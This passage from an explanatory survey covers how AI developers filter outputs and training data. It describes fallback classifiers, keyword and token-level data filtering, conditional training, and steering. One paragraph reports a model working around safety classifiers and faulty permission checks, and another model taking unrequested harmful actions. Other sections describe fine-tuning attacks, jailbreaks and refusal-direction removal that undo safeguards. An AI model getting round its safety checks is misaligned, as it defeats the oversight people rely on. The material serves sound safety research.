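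Unlike rejection sampling, a fallback gets its answer from another model, so it still works when the first one almost never writes anything acceptable. It also makes false positives less disruptive, as it did for AI Dungeon's players. A biologist with a harmless question still gets an answer, but from a weaker model in the field where the biologist most needs a strong one. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions triggered the switch.

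Filters are also quick to change. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the card because it had changed the safeguard for frontier AI development, which now also switched to an Opus model. Anthropic could change the safeguard without retraining Fable 5.

The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, describes the same arrangement for a newer model. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for security flaws. Vetted life scientists can get Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned a similar programme for security work. Anthropic decides who gets looser safeguards, unlike AI Dungeon, which let adult players choose a looser filter themselves.

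In its summary of the card, Anthropic compares how often the classifiers interrupt legitimate work but doesn't give a rate, so a security engineer can't tell whether to expect an interruption every month or every hour. Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks, and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless uses. The 0.05% figure for Sonnet 4.5 isn't a good guide to the rate, since that system looked only for content about weapons of mass destruction, and legitimate programmers ask about security much more often than about such weapons.

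### Judging the system or the model

Whether Fable 5.1 is under control depends on whether one judges the model or the whole system. On one view, only the system's output matters, so if nobody can get weapon instructions from Fable 5.1, it makes no difference that the model could write them. Anthropic's 2025 comparison supports this view, because safety training barely reduced the harmful answers to the attackers' prompts, while the classifiers removed nearly all of them. This view also fits the fact that Anthropic can give a vetted researcher access that it denies to the public.

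The other view is that a model whose tendencies are unchanged is not controlled, because harmful outputs are blocked only while the filter is in place and working. Anyone who obtained Fable 5.1's parameters would have the same model as Mythos 5.1, without either product's classifiers. Facebook's researchers made this objection to a separate safety layer, and it is a reason to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data instead. Theoretical work has also found limits to what filtering can achieve.

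The case for the model-level view is stronger when a model acts on its own, for instance by running programs. The UK AI Security Institute tested a model with the model's classifiers switched off and reported that it took harmful actions no one had requested. Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks during internal use. These and related cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Even so, a filter is less dependable if the model behind it sometimes works around it.

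The system-level view works better for the risk that a member of the public learns to make a weapon from Anthropic's service, since the harm can happen only if the answer reaches them. It is too narrow for stolen parameters, or for a model that does damage while carrying out a task. Anthropic's testing reflects this. It tests Mythos to find out what the model can do and Fable to find out what the public gets. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" rather than "very low". It said in an August 2026 risk report that it had become less certain after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. A more accurate biology classifier on Fable 5.1 would not lower that estimate.

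## Removing unwanted text before training

Removing unwanted text before training changes the model itself, so unlike an output filter, it still affects a stolen copy or a model that anyone can download. DeepMind's 2021 comparison showed that filtering the data made a model less toxic but also weaker. More recent work has mostly had the narrower aim of keeping a model from learning particular facts.

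### Addresses, word lists and classifiers

Most developers filter training data with simple rules. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual ones, which drop pages that come from particular web addresses or contain explicit profanity, and which remove only a small amount of harmful text. Checking an address takes almost no computation because the program doesn't have to read the page. But blocking a whole site also removes its harmless pages, and leaves in copies of the harmful ones from other sites. Facebook's researchers had a similar problem when they removed Reddit posts by author.

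A word list can distinguish between pages on the same site, but it ignores context. The list used to filter C4 removed some text in African-American English along with the obscenities, and a medical page can easily contain a word that also appears in pornography.

A classifier takes context into account, but when harmful text is rare, most of what it flags may be harmless. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a check of 975 web documents that a safety classifier had rated as severe. Only 2.7% were severe, and 61% were benign. Typical false positives included source code, safety data sheets and records of who owns a web address. The project kept the flagged documents and added commentary to them, so the false positives did little harm. Deleting them would have removed more than 20 benign documents for every severe one.

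*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer used automated filters to remove "not safe for work" content and personal data before training, then did a separate round of safety training. The developer plans to add filters tailored to individual harms.

A classifier can make the same mistakes on training data as on outputs, but the consequences differ. Suppose a filter for sexual content also rejects text about breast cancer screening. If it filters outputs, it blocks some answers about screening, users notice, and the developer can change the threshold the same day. If it filters training data, the model learns less about screening and may give wrong answers, while users see no sign that anything was removed. Unwanted text that an output filter misses reaches a reader, whereas one missed document among hundreds of millions in the training data may teach the model very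 little.

### How *Deep Ignorance* screened 410 million documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning about biological weapons. Several AI companies had said they filtered their training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published their method and their models. They used published biology papers and exam questions on related subjects, such as modifying viruses, as a stand-in for real weapon instructions.

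Their word list came from 15,231 of these papers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, picked out scientific terms from each paper, then checked whether each was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology. This left 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document with at least two of them.

Flagged documents could then go to a classifier, a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, which are very unlike most web text, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. They set the threshold at 0.0105, so the classifier kept only documents it scored as almost certainly harmless.

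In tests, the word list caught 98% of the relevant texts, but about half of what it flagged was irrelevant. The list includes "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine", which also appear in ordinary health articles. The list was less precise on the web. Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged web documents, and the counts in the paper imply that only about 11% were relevant. The list flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main training set. If Llama's labels are right and the sample was typical, deleting every flagged document meant losing about 30 million irrelevant documents to remove about 4 million relevant ones.

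O'Brien and colleagues accepted this drawback in their "strong" filter, which used only the word list. Their "weak" filter also used only the list for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, a richer mix with many academic papers and practice questions, it used the classifier to restore some documents that the list had flagged. The researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each filtered version and another on unfiltered data. They replaced the removed documents, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens with very little repeated text.

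The exam questions needed filtering as well. Choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other models could answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. The researchers removed those 405, which left 868. They also ran a harder test in which the model assigned a probability to each answer without seeing the other options, and the most probable answer counted as its choice. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

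| Training data | Risky biology, options shown | Risky biology, options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models did about as well as guessing when they weren't shown the answer options, but stayed well above chance when they were, perhaps because a model can rule out implausible answers without knowing the right one. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word. LAMBADA scores rose by a similar amount after the models had extra training on multiple-choice questions, so the filter probably didn't make the model better.

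The word list missed 2% of relevant texts in tests, so some must have reached the model, but the model still scored at chance on the harder test. Data filtering can apparently work despite a miss rate that would be serious in an output filter.

### Teaching the model what it missed

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the biology papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 parameter updates on about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times what models with protections added after training had withstood.

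They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal state when it processes harmful text. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering until somebody fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. Companies routinely fine-tune open models for harmless purposes, so they could remove a protection by accident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports one explanation, that safety fine-tuning often puts a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

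Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract, so a filtered model that can search the web could find the missing facts and use them. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with each question.

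The researchers doubt that search makes such a model much more dangerous, since a person could run the same search. This argument is persuasive for facts that a person can look up and understand, but less so when the hard part is understanding a technical paper.

The researchers also had Claude rewrite the biology papers with false details, then mixed the altered papers into the last stage of training. This didn't improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the exam. The researchers suspect that the altered papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

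### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page. An article about water-saving greenhouses might mention food poisoning in one sentence, and a filter that removes medical text would have to delete the whole article or keep that sentence. Even small amounts of text can affect what a model learns. GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in the English pages it was trained on.

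In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the unwanted tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related field. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never saw them.

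The researchers needed a label for every token, which would have been very slow to produce by hand. They took a Google model whose internal state others had already broken down into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text, and identified 600 features for medical subjects. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it could cover "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running the Google model on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" means different things in medicine and computing.

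The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much filtering reduced each one's ability to predict medical text. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model's loss with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Loss may exaggerate the effect, because token filtering directly removes the training on those words. But the token-filtered model also scored near chance on two medical exams, and its written answers to health questions rated at least ten times lower for correctness. It became slightly worse at biology, with no measurable loss of ability in other subjects.

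Some of the wrong answers became repetitive, such as one that called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Others were mostly coherent but false, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge may answer anyway, so a developer would still have to train it to decline such questions.

Token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse health questions and answer others. After this training, the model whose filtered tokens had been replaced with blank markers refused twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

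The method depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold compensated for poor labels by removing more medical text, but it also removed more ordinary text. Losing ordinary text affected larger models less because they learned more from what remained.

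### Later tests of how long the ignorance lasts

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison on models of up to 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, this took 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. This confirms that filtering tokens gives more protection, but the factor of 2.2 is well below the roughly ninefold difference that Rathi and Radford's figures imply for a 1.8-billion-parameter model.

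Both amounts are tiny compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens the model had learned from. Undoing token filtering took about 0.001% as much text. *Deep Ignorance* had reported resistance to training on 300 million tokens, but it tested whether a model could answer questions. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are written long before it learns much medicine.

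Glarou and Jaggi added a second step to document filtering. Every 50 training steps, they adjusted the model to predict some of the removed medical text worse. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and general loss barely changed. Loss on biology questions rose, but only slightly more than with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, though the largest model was still small, at 1 billion parameters.

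Results were less encouraging for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data. Filtering weakened the models on viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model (3 billion parameters).

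Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one fine-tuning run against the *Deep Ignorance* model would cost about $50. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the filtered model's advantage can vanish or reverse in short fine-tuning runs.

Computing power is therefore a weak barrier to attackers. Suitable data may be a stronger one, because the $50 covers only the computing, for an attacker who already has the right texts. O'Brien and colleagues note that their biology papers and related test materials cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and that real weapon instructions should be harder to collect. They also concede that nobody has measured how much good data an attacker would need.

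It is also uncertain whether filtering will work on much larger models. In the experiments so far, filtering had more effect as models grew. But as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models that learn more from each example will need increasingly extensive filtering.

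### Missing knowledge and unwanted manner

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), by Longpre and colleagues, found that filtering toxic text out of training data can leave a model less likely to write such text but worse at identifying it. Later fine-tuning reduced these effects but didn't eliminate them. DeepMind had seen a small loss of this kind in 2021.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Maini and colleagues, combines filtering with rewriting. In one of its templates, a language model turns a harmful text into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school child. The parent has to cover the original ideas, explain why each troubling idea is sensitive, and say nothing that would be unsafe out of context. A model trained on the conversation can learn about the subject without learning to imitate the original text.

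The project's comparisons give a reason not to rely on filtering alone. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Maini's team found that models trained on filtered data and then fine-tuned for safety were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered models with the same fine-tuning. O'Brien's team tested two of the project's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered data and one not. Filtering made the model only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. Circuit breaking, which fine-tuning had easily undone in the biology experiments, protected these models well.

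O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can keep a model from learning specific knowledge, but does not prevent what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model trained on none of them cannot easily state it. Insults need only ordinary words and an attitude, so a model trained on text that contains no insults still has the material for many.

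The results on knowledge mostly fit this claim. The filtered biology models scored at chance on questions without answer options, and the token-filtered medical models could barely answer health questions. But models can infer some knowledge from related subjects. When Maiwald's protein models were scaled from the smallest size to the largest, the version trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as the unfiltered version at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Filtering should work best on facts that a model can't infer from related ones.

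Filtering training data does affect a model's manner. DeepMind's strictest data filter roughly halved the share of toxic prompts that led to a toxic continuation. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrote the toxic parts of a training set instead of deleting them, and reports that models trained on the result were substantially less toxic. Stronger rewriting settings could also weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity and make the writing more like a template, which matters for fiction. These methods make a model offensive less often but don't make it unable to be offensive. Two in five toxic prompts still drew a toxic continuation from DeepMind's most filtered model.

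*No Safe Dose* (2026) tested similar filtering on image generators, training them on data from which a classifier had removed all the images it considered unsafe. One of them still produced unsafe images for 16.6% of the test prompts. Further training on a small set of attractive, safe images raised the rate to 25.3%. The model may have combined harmless elements into unsafe images, though the classifier may also have missed some unsafe images in the training data.

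The same distinction may explain why filtering made refusals easier in medicine but harder for toxicity. A model trained without medical tokens can detect that a question contains words it has hardly seen, and learn to refuse such questions. A model trained without toxic text has still seen all the words in a toxic remark, just not in that combination. Rathi and Radford tested this explanation by checking whether their models could distinguish neurology text from infectious disease text. The filtered models did worse at this than the unfiltered one, although they separated medicine from everything else almost as well. Filtering would therefore make it harder for a developer to set different rules for different kinds of medical question.

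Adding good examples may therefore shape a model's manner better than removing bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) improved models' behavior by adding synthetic documents to their training data, and suggests that developers could do this without filtering for alignment. Explicit sexual text is probably a matter of manner too, since a model can assemble a sex scene from romance novels and anatomy, but these experiments didn't test it.

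### Cost, correction and public weights

Filtering training data takes little computation compared with training. The most computationally intensive filter in *Deep Ignorance* added 0.83% to the computation for one model, and screening the documents took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The paper's estimate omits the word list because it needed so little computation. The developer filters the data once, whereas an output filter adds computation to every reply.

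However, mistakes in filtering training data take longer and cost more to correct than mistakes in an output filter. Changing the word list and retraining the model would have taken about five days on 128 chips, for a model far smaller than a commercial one. *Deep Ignorance* needed a $476,000 computing contract for its training runs, so few developers could afford to test many thresholds this way.

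Removing too much text is easier to fix than removing too little. If a filter has removed too much, the developer can continue training on the missing text, and Rathi and Radford found evidence that this would be reasonably efficient. If it has removed too little, the developer has to train a new model or try to remove what the existing one learned from the unwanted text, and with most removal methods, fine-tuning quickly restores it.

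If a developer publishes a model's weights, a data filter works only until someone fine-tunes the model on the missing material or supplies that material in a prompt. The filter gives some protection against dangerous knowledge, because that material is hard to find. It gives much less against offensive text, because the web contains plenty of insults and the model needs to train on only a few.

Developers who keep their weights private can use both kinds of filter. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. Anthropic already separates users this way with its Fable and Mythos products, but both contain the same knowledge, so a successful jailbreak of Fable could release it. Jailbreaking a filtered model would release less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider offer a single filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to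 a database of the removed material. The model's ability to use information in a prompt is a weakness when the weights are public, but here it would let the provider decide who gets the knowledge.

Data filtering could also help output filters. A model that doesn't know a dangerous procedure would have to work it out step by step. Rathi and Radford expect this extra reasoning to give classifiers more text in which to detect what the user wants.

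## Keeping unwanted text in training and labelling it

A developer who has scored a training set with a classifier can keep the unwanted passages and add the scores to the training text as labels. The model then learns from all of the text and also learns which passages are unwanted, so the developer can request the wanted kind when generating. Some researchers have deliberately added toxic text to the training set to see whether it makes a model easier to detoxify afterwards.

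### Conditional training

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested a labelling method called conditional training. A classifier scores each sentence of the training text, or each line if the text is code. A program puts a "good" marker before each passage with an acceptable score and a "bad" marker before the others. The model trains on the marked text using ordinary next-token prediction. To generate text, the program gives the model the good marker first.

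A model that had learned the marked text perfectly would write a sentence x after a good marker with probability

p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

Here p(good | x) is 1 for a sentence that the classifier accepts and 0 for the rest, and p(good) is the share of sentences it accepts. This is the formula for rejection sampling, with p(good) as the acceptance rate Z. Conditional training therefore has the same target distribution as filtering outputs with the same classifier, but it doesn't require repeated draws. If 5% of sentences were bad, independently of one another, a filter would accept 36% of 20-sentence texts and need about 2.8 draws per accepted text, while the trained model would need one. But the trained model only approximates the formula, so unlike a strict filter, it can still produce unwanted text, with a small probability.

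Markers appear throughout the training text, so the model could generate a bad marker partway through its output and continue with unwanted text. In the toxicity and personal information experiments in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the program prevented this by setting the probability of both the good and bad markers to zero during generation.

### Three tests against filtering and fine-tuning

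Korbak and colleagues trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens each. They had three aims, each with its own automatic scorer:

- To avoid offensive text, they used Detoxify, an openly available toxicity classifier.
- To avoid personal information, they used software that detects names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details.
- To write tidy Python code, they used a program that counts violations of PEP 8, the language's style guide.

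For comparison, they also trained models on filtered data. They dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest until each model had seen the same number of tokens.

The researchers then generated 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for an ordinary model and 0.0011 for one with conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted output in all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on code style.

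Filtering did worse on general ability, which the researchers measured mainly by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model and GPT-3. On personal information and code style, filtering moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method. Models trained with conditional training predicted the last word of a LAMBADA passage correctly slightly more often than ordinary models, and they came closest to matching ordinary models on a set of language-understanding tests. But conditional training made the models worse at solving programming problems, and only filtering matched the ordinary model when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

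Korbak and colleagues also tested adding the markers later. They took ordinary models 50% or 90% of the way through training and used feedback from the scorers for the rest. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when feedback began at 50% and 0.0023 when it began at 90%. The models trained with markers throughout also withstood attacks for longer. Another language model wrote prompts designed to draw out personal information and improved them over ten rounds. After all ten rounds, the prompts drew out as much from the model trained with markers throughout as they had from a fine-tuned model after one.

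In a forum post with the same title as their paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the researchers suggest that learning good behaviour from the start is easier than forgetting bad behaviour, though they admit they have no strong evidence for this explanation. They also tried fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, but left it out because its results weren't competitive with their other fine-tuning. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the reinforcement learning that companies use on their chatbots.

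The same scorers labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model trained on Detoxify's labels may partly have learned what Detoxify scores as toxic. The attacks were still becoming more effective after ten rounds, so the markers made misuse harder but did not prevent it.

Training documents can be labelled with their web addresses instead of toxicity classifier scores. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained this way. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made their output less toxic. This also worked on models trained without addresses, but less well. Address labels cost nothing and don't depend on how a toxicity classifier scores a dialect, but asking for text like Wikipedia's also rules out much text that isn't toxic.

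### Adding 4chan to the training data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with C4, the filtered web collection from DeepMind's comparison, and added posts from 4chan as an extreme example of toxic text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, with 4chan shares from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. Every version had the same amount of C4, so the posts didn't replace any clean text.

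The idea behind the experiment is that a model represents a property, such as toxicity, as a direction in its internal state. A model has more properties to represent than it has dimensions, so some of the directions overlap. Li and colleagues call the worst overlap a property's entanglement:

entanglement of property i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other properties j

Each v is a direction with length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a property's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it is the same as another or its exact opposite. Suppose toxicity had an entanglement of 0.8, and the overlapping property was informality. Pushing the internal state 10 units away from toxicity would also push it 8 units along the informality direction. With an entanglement of 0.4, it would move only 4 units along that direction.

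The researchers measured entanglement in a toy model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Average entanglement could not fall below √((12−4)/(11·4)), or 0.43, and in practice it was around 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of them.

In the language models, Li and colleagues instead trained linear probes to recognise toxic text from each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none, and more of the heads yielded highly accurate probes. Toxicity was therefore easier to detect inside the model, but this doesn't establish that the direction for toxicity overlapped less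 with those for other properties, since a probe can be accurate even when directions overlap.

### How much easier the models were to detoxify

The researchers detoxified the models mainly with inference-time intervention, a steering method related to PPLM. While the model generated text, they shifted the activations of 30 chosen attention heads away from toxicity, testing three strengths. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning, a written instruction to be respectful, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

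The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one whose training data included 10% 4chan. The toxicity scores come from Perspective and run from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a set of prompts about 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities. RTP is RealToxicityPrompts. The loss figures are for ordinary web text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | RTP, C4 only | Loss, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
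|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

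The 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment applied to both. Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. With more 4chan, the steered models became more toxic again, though they were still less toxic than the steered C4 model.

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the C4 model. It raised the 4chan model's loss to 3.23, which means the model typically gave the right next token a probability of about 4%, down from about 7% without steering. Comparing models with similar losses is therefore fairer. With weak steering, the two models have almost equal losses, and the 4chan model is less toxic on both sets of prompts. The C4 model with strong steering and the 4chan model with medium steering also have similar losses, but in that comparison the 4chan model is less toxic only on ToxiGen. On RealToxicityPrompts,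 the C4 model does slightly better, at 13.3 against 14.3.

The DPO result is stronger evidence, because toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell by more than half with almost no difference in loss. With ordinary fine-tuning, adding 4chan barely helped. Li and colleagues also tested the strongly steered models on 200 harmful requests with automatically optimised jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be chance.

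### Does a model have to know what to avoid?

Li and colleagues explain their results by saying that a model with a better representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it. The 4chan posts may instead have helped because they were informal conversation, which C4 may lack. The researchers didn't train a model on harmless forum posts to check.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues included that comparison in a related experiment in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025). They continued training a one-billion-parameter OLMo model with toxic Reddit documents mixed in. Toxicity became easier to detect from the model's internal state when they added the toxic sentences from those documents, but not when they added only the harmless ones. This supports the first half of the explanation, that exposure improves the representation. Wang and colleagues didn't test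 whether the models also became easier to steer.

A model can learn to recognise toxic text without being trained to produce it. In Wang and colleagues' method, the model reads the toxic tokens but is not trained to predict them. One version of Rathi and Radford's later experiments on medicine used the same approach. Wang and colleagues' method made toxicity easier to detect than ordinary training on the same text did, without making the model's output more toxic.

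Two studies support the link between labelling and steering. *Safety Pretraining* scattered a warning marker through harmful training documents. During generation, a program compares several possible continuations and discards the half after which the model assigns the marker the highest probability. The language model thus serves as its own filter classifier, much as in Director. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time with the full method and about 30% of the time with a model that had seen the marker only in fine-tuning. A model trained only on the safest documents did worse than one trained on unfiltered data, at 43.8% against 38.8%.

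*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* examines the timing. Harmful and harmless text were easiest to tell apart inside the model, and this kind of steering worked best, when the markers were present from the start. With ordinary sampling, however, models were safest when they trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training and the harmful material was added after that. Both studies also added rewritten documents and examples of refusals, and the two papers share several authors, so they are weak evidence that exposure alone helps.

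Other results suggest that "must" is too strong. Steering also reduced the toxicity of the model trained on C4 alone, from 31.2 to 13.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, so the little toxicity left in C4 was enough to produce a usable steering direction. Korbak's filtered models rarely produced toxic text even without steering. Exposure to toxic text in training seems to help most when the developer plans to intervene later, or when users will push the model towards toxicity.

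All these models are small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. A larger model has more dimensions and is trained on far more text, so it might learn to represent toxicity even if much less than 10% of its training data were toxic. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right percentage by experiment.

The argument for keeping and labelling unwanted text doesn't carry over to dangerous knowledge. As Rathi and Radford found with medicine, removing a subject from the training data can make refusals easier to teach. Including weapon instructions would also teach them to the model, which could then reveal them if steering failed.

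### A setting that works in both directions

Labelling shares features with both filtering outputs and controlling data. The developer changes the training data, but can also adjust a setting for each generated text, as with a filter's threshold. Unlike a filter, this setting makes wanted text more likely from the first sample.

By the same formula, a model started with the bad marker should write the kind of text that the classifier rejects. Facebook had already shown this with a chatbot, using a "cruel" style label. A crime writer could find this useful. In their forum post, Korbak and his co-authors imagine labelling text for many separate preferences, though their experiments used only one pair of markers at a time. Separate labels could let a writer ask for violence without sex, which AI Dungeon's three levels don't allow.

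A company that runs the model on its own servers can insert the marker itself and decide which settings users get. Wang and colleagues object to such labels because anyone can choose the bad marker once the weights are public. With Li's models, a user would only need to leave the steering off. Without steering, the 4chan model scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, about 50% higher than the model trained only on C4.

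A clear internal representation may also help an attacker. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on harmful documents with comments written from the viewpoint of a well-behaved assistant. These models resisted jailbreaks better than models trained on filtered data. But removing the direction associated with refusal from the models' internal state made all of them vulnerable, and those trained with comments lost the most resistance. This may be because a model that separates harmful from harmless text more cleanly gives an attacker a more precise target. Even after the attack, the best of the models trained with comments made better choices in moral dilemmas than the other models did.

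Wang's method has no marker that anyone could reverse to produce toxic text, because the model never trains on writing the toxic passages. This also leaves a novelist who wants a convincing villain without a setting for making the text more toxic.

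## Training a model on the outputs a filter accepts

A developer who already filters a model's outputs can sample many generations, keep those that a filter classifier accepts or a curation model scores highly, and fine-tune the model on them. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model. LaMDA's developers did something close to this when they used its own scores to select dialogue for fine-tuning. The method has since become routine. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, from a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teaches it as a simple step to learn before full reinforcement learning.

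### One round in numbers

In the earlier example, 5% of the model's generations are unwanted, and the filter misses 2% of unwanted texts and rejects 25% of acceptable ones. Out of 100,000 generations, 71,350 pass and form the new training set. Of these, 100 are unwanted, or about 0.14%.

Unwanted text will make up 0.14% of the fine-tuned model's output only if the model reproduces the training set's distribution exactly and users give it the same mix of prompts as the training set. Real fine-tuning doesn't reproduce the distribution exactly, because the model keeps some of its earlier behavior.

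A second round with the same filter would leave the share at 0.14% if the model had learned the accepted set perfectly. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the 100 unwanted texts that passed once would pass again, and the model would write only texts that the filter accepts. If the filter instead missed texts at random, independently each time, the second round would cut the share by the same factor as the first, to about 0.004%. More rounds can bring an imperfectly trained model closer to 0.14%, but going below that requires a better filter or new labels.

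In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), Wang, Ping and colleagues at Nvidia tested a single round of this training. They had a model with 1.3 billion parameters generate 100,000 documents without a prompt, scored the documents with Perspective, and fine-tuned the model on the less toxic half. On RealToxicityPrompts, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 59% to 38%. Rejection sampling from the original model lowered it to 39% but took four times as long, and combining the two methods lowered it to 21%. The fine-tuned model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text (its perplexity rose from 10.2 to 11.2), but its average accuracy on nine other tasks didn't fall.

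The assumption about fit failed on the hardest prompts. After training, 75% of toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation, down from 90%. The model was trained on harmless documents it had generated, which contain few toxic openings.

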